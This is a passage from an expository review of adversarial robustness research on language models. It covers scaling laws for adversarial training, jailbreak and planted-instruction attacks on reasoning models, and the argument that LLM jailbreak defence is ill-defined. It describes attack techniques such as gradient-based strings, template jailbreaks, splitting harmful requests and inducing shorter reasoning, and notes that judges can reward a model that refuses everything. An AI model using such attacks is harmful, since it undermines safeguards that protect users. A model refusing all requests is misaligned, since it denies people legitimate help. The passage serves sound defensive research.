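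Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured both trends in a reanalysis of the Pythia data, using an analysis plan registered before he examined the results. His target was an attack success rate of at most 10%, with accuracy on unaltered inputs changing by no more than 2 points. For spam classifiers with N parameters, the computation needed grew like N^0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), and the number of training examples fell like N^(−0.42). A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times the computation but 38% as many examples.

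Pretraining computation grows faster than this. Every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so pretraining computation is proportional to N. Reaching the target took computation equal to about 0.3% of pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest that Canale included, which has 2.6 billion parameters.

These shares are small, but adversarial training still took much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. The shares are equivalent to training on about 900 million tokens for the smallest model and 90 million for the largest. Ordinary fine-tuning went through 20,000 emails three times, which is 18 million tokens if the average email has 300. On that assumption, adversarial training took about 50 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning for the smallest model and five times as much for the largest.

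The exponent of 0.60 is uncertain because the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds against attacks that slowly grew stronger, while the largest trained for only five. This may have inflated the values measured for small models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared one procedure and give an estimate of 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. Canale's study is a single-author preprint, and he does not claim that it applies to the assistants people use.

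The choice of training attack mattered too. Training against random strings never brought the gradient-based attack's success rate below 15% at any model size. Robustness also depended on where the adversary put the string. Howe and colleagues trained models against strings at the end of the input, then tested them against strings placed elsewhere. When the string came 90% of the way through the input, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones lost more. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust.

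### More computation for both sides

For any given model size, attackers gained more than defenders from extra computation. In spam detection, doubling the computation used for adversarial training increased the computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate, but less than doubled it. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, the computation needed to attack a large enough model could grow faster than the computation needed to defend it. This is an extrapolation about growth rates, not a comparison of total computation, since the defender trains the model once while the attacker needs more computation for every input.

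Increasing a model's size also raises the computation needed for some attacks more than for others. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation it takes to get a harmful answer to half of a set of harmful requests. A gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. Much of this increase arises because each step of the attack runs the model many times, and the larger model has 14 times as many parameters. Another attack, which puts the request into ready-made templates, takes much less computation, and the amount rose only 2.8-fold. Within ten attempts, this attack still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model, compared with 99% for the smaller one.

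### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more computation when it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason step by step before they reply. The researchers, most of them from OpenAI, did not adversarially train the models for these tasks or give them any information about the attacks.

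In one test, the prompt contained a maths problem and a passage that the model was told to ignore. The adversary wrote the passage, trying to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. For an attack of fixed strength, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases it rose first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to follow the adversary's instructions at all. Longer reasoning also helped when the adversary planted instructions in a web page, and it improved accuracy on adversarially altered images, though those images had been made to fool a different model.

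Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They found successful attacks at every level, but these took more attempts as reasoning increased, from an average of 11 at the lowest level to about 16 at the three middle levels and nearly 23 at the highest. They then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels. At the lowest level, 36% of the prompts from other levels worked, compared with about 20% at each of the top three.

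Longer reasoning made little difference against an automated attacker that could reword harmful requests freely and learn from its failures. This attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blamed the grading, because the attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent. An informative answer to the reworded request might then no longer break the model's rules, but the grader still counted it as a failure by the model. Longer reasoning did help against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

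They also found that longer reasoning doesn't help on every input. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often on inputs where the model had reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it was stuck in unproductive loops. Adversaries can also induce a model to reason less, an attack that worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller, openly available models can also benefit from longer reasoning. But if the intermediate steps are accessible, robustness consistently falls as the reasoning gets longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and proposed that the gain grows as the attacked inputs more closely resemble the model's training data. Even light fine-tuning on attacked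 data should therefore make longer reasoning more useful. On this account, longer reasoning adds to robust training but can't replace it.

### When nobody can list the perturbations

The theorems on robust learning assume that each input has a fixed perturbation set and a correct label. The spam task meets both conditions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to add ten tokens to an email. The sample bound for a single run of RERM depends on the natural logarithm of this number, about 108, compared with 8,700 for a CIFAR-10 image. Adding a meaningless string rarely changes whether an email is spam. Howe and colleagues checked samples by hand on tasks whose design didn't guarantee that labels stayed the same.

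In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that harmful requests to language models meet neither condition. An attack on an image classifier must change the image only slightly, because if it replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A seriously harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on how an adversary may reword a request. RERM and adversarial training both require a definition of what the adversary can do. Developers therefore train against known attacks, and attackers then find new ones, as Zaremba and colleagues note.

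A useful perturbation set would have to contain only the versions of a request that are still harmful, and people disagree about which those are. If the set included every possible text, only a model that treats every request alike, for instance by refusing them all, would count as robust.

This disagreement resembles the difference between the original-label and true-label definitions. The automated attacker in the misuse experiment succeeded if a reworded request keeps its original label, but some of the model's answers may have been correct if the request is relabeled after rewording. In a related test, a grader marked a general account of how people have plagiarized academic work, and counted it as help with wrongdoing, though Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in it.

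Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that this moves the problem to the judge, which may itself be open to attack. Many judges also count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

They argue that it is hard to say what a model must never output, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They make this argument in reply to the objection that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image attacks, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs and needn't classify every input correctly.

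Another reply to Rando and colleagues' pessimism, which they accept, is that robustness can still be measured on narrower tasks. For scientific purposes, they recommend studying well-defined sub-problems, as researchers once did with small image perturbations. The spam and arithmetic tests are examples. Planted instructions are an intermediate case, because the adversary may write anything but researchers can check directly whether a model sent an email it shouldn't have. Rando and colleagues warn that well-defined problems can still be hard, since small image perturbations remain unsolved after a decade. But they see little hope for the open-ended problems if researchers can't make progress on the narrow ones.

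### Effort and intrinsic cost

A successful defence sets an upper bound on the compute and data needed for robustness. In the Pythia experiments, a spam filter learned to withstand at least 90% of attempts by a particular attack, using no new labelled emails and extra compute equal to less than 1% of that used in pretraining. This bound applies only to the attacks tested, because a stronger attack might find misleading strings that the gradient-based search missed.

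A failed defence doesn't establish the minimum data or computation needed for robustness, because a better method might have succeeded. If researchers had trained Pythia models only against random strings, they might have concluded that these models can't become robust at any size.

An assistant's robustness also depends heavily on what its developers train it for. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked successive versions of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. After its developers had fine-tuned it on example answers, the template attack succeeded on 50% of harmful requests. Two further stages of training raised this to 90% without changing the model's size.

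A proof that robustness intrinsically requires more data or computation than accuracy has to cover every possible learner, as the theorem for two Gaussian classes does. Researchers could at least state such a theorem for spam filters, because the task specifies which strings the adversary may add and what the right answer is. To state one for open-ended requests, they would first have to agree on what the adversary may add and which answers are right.
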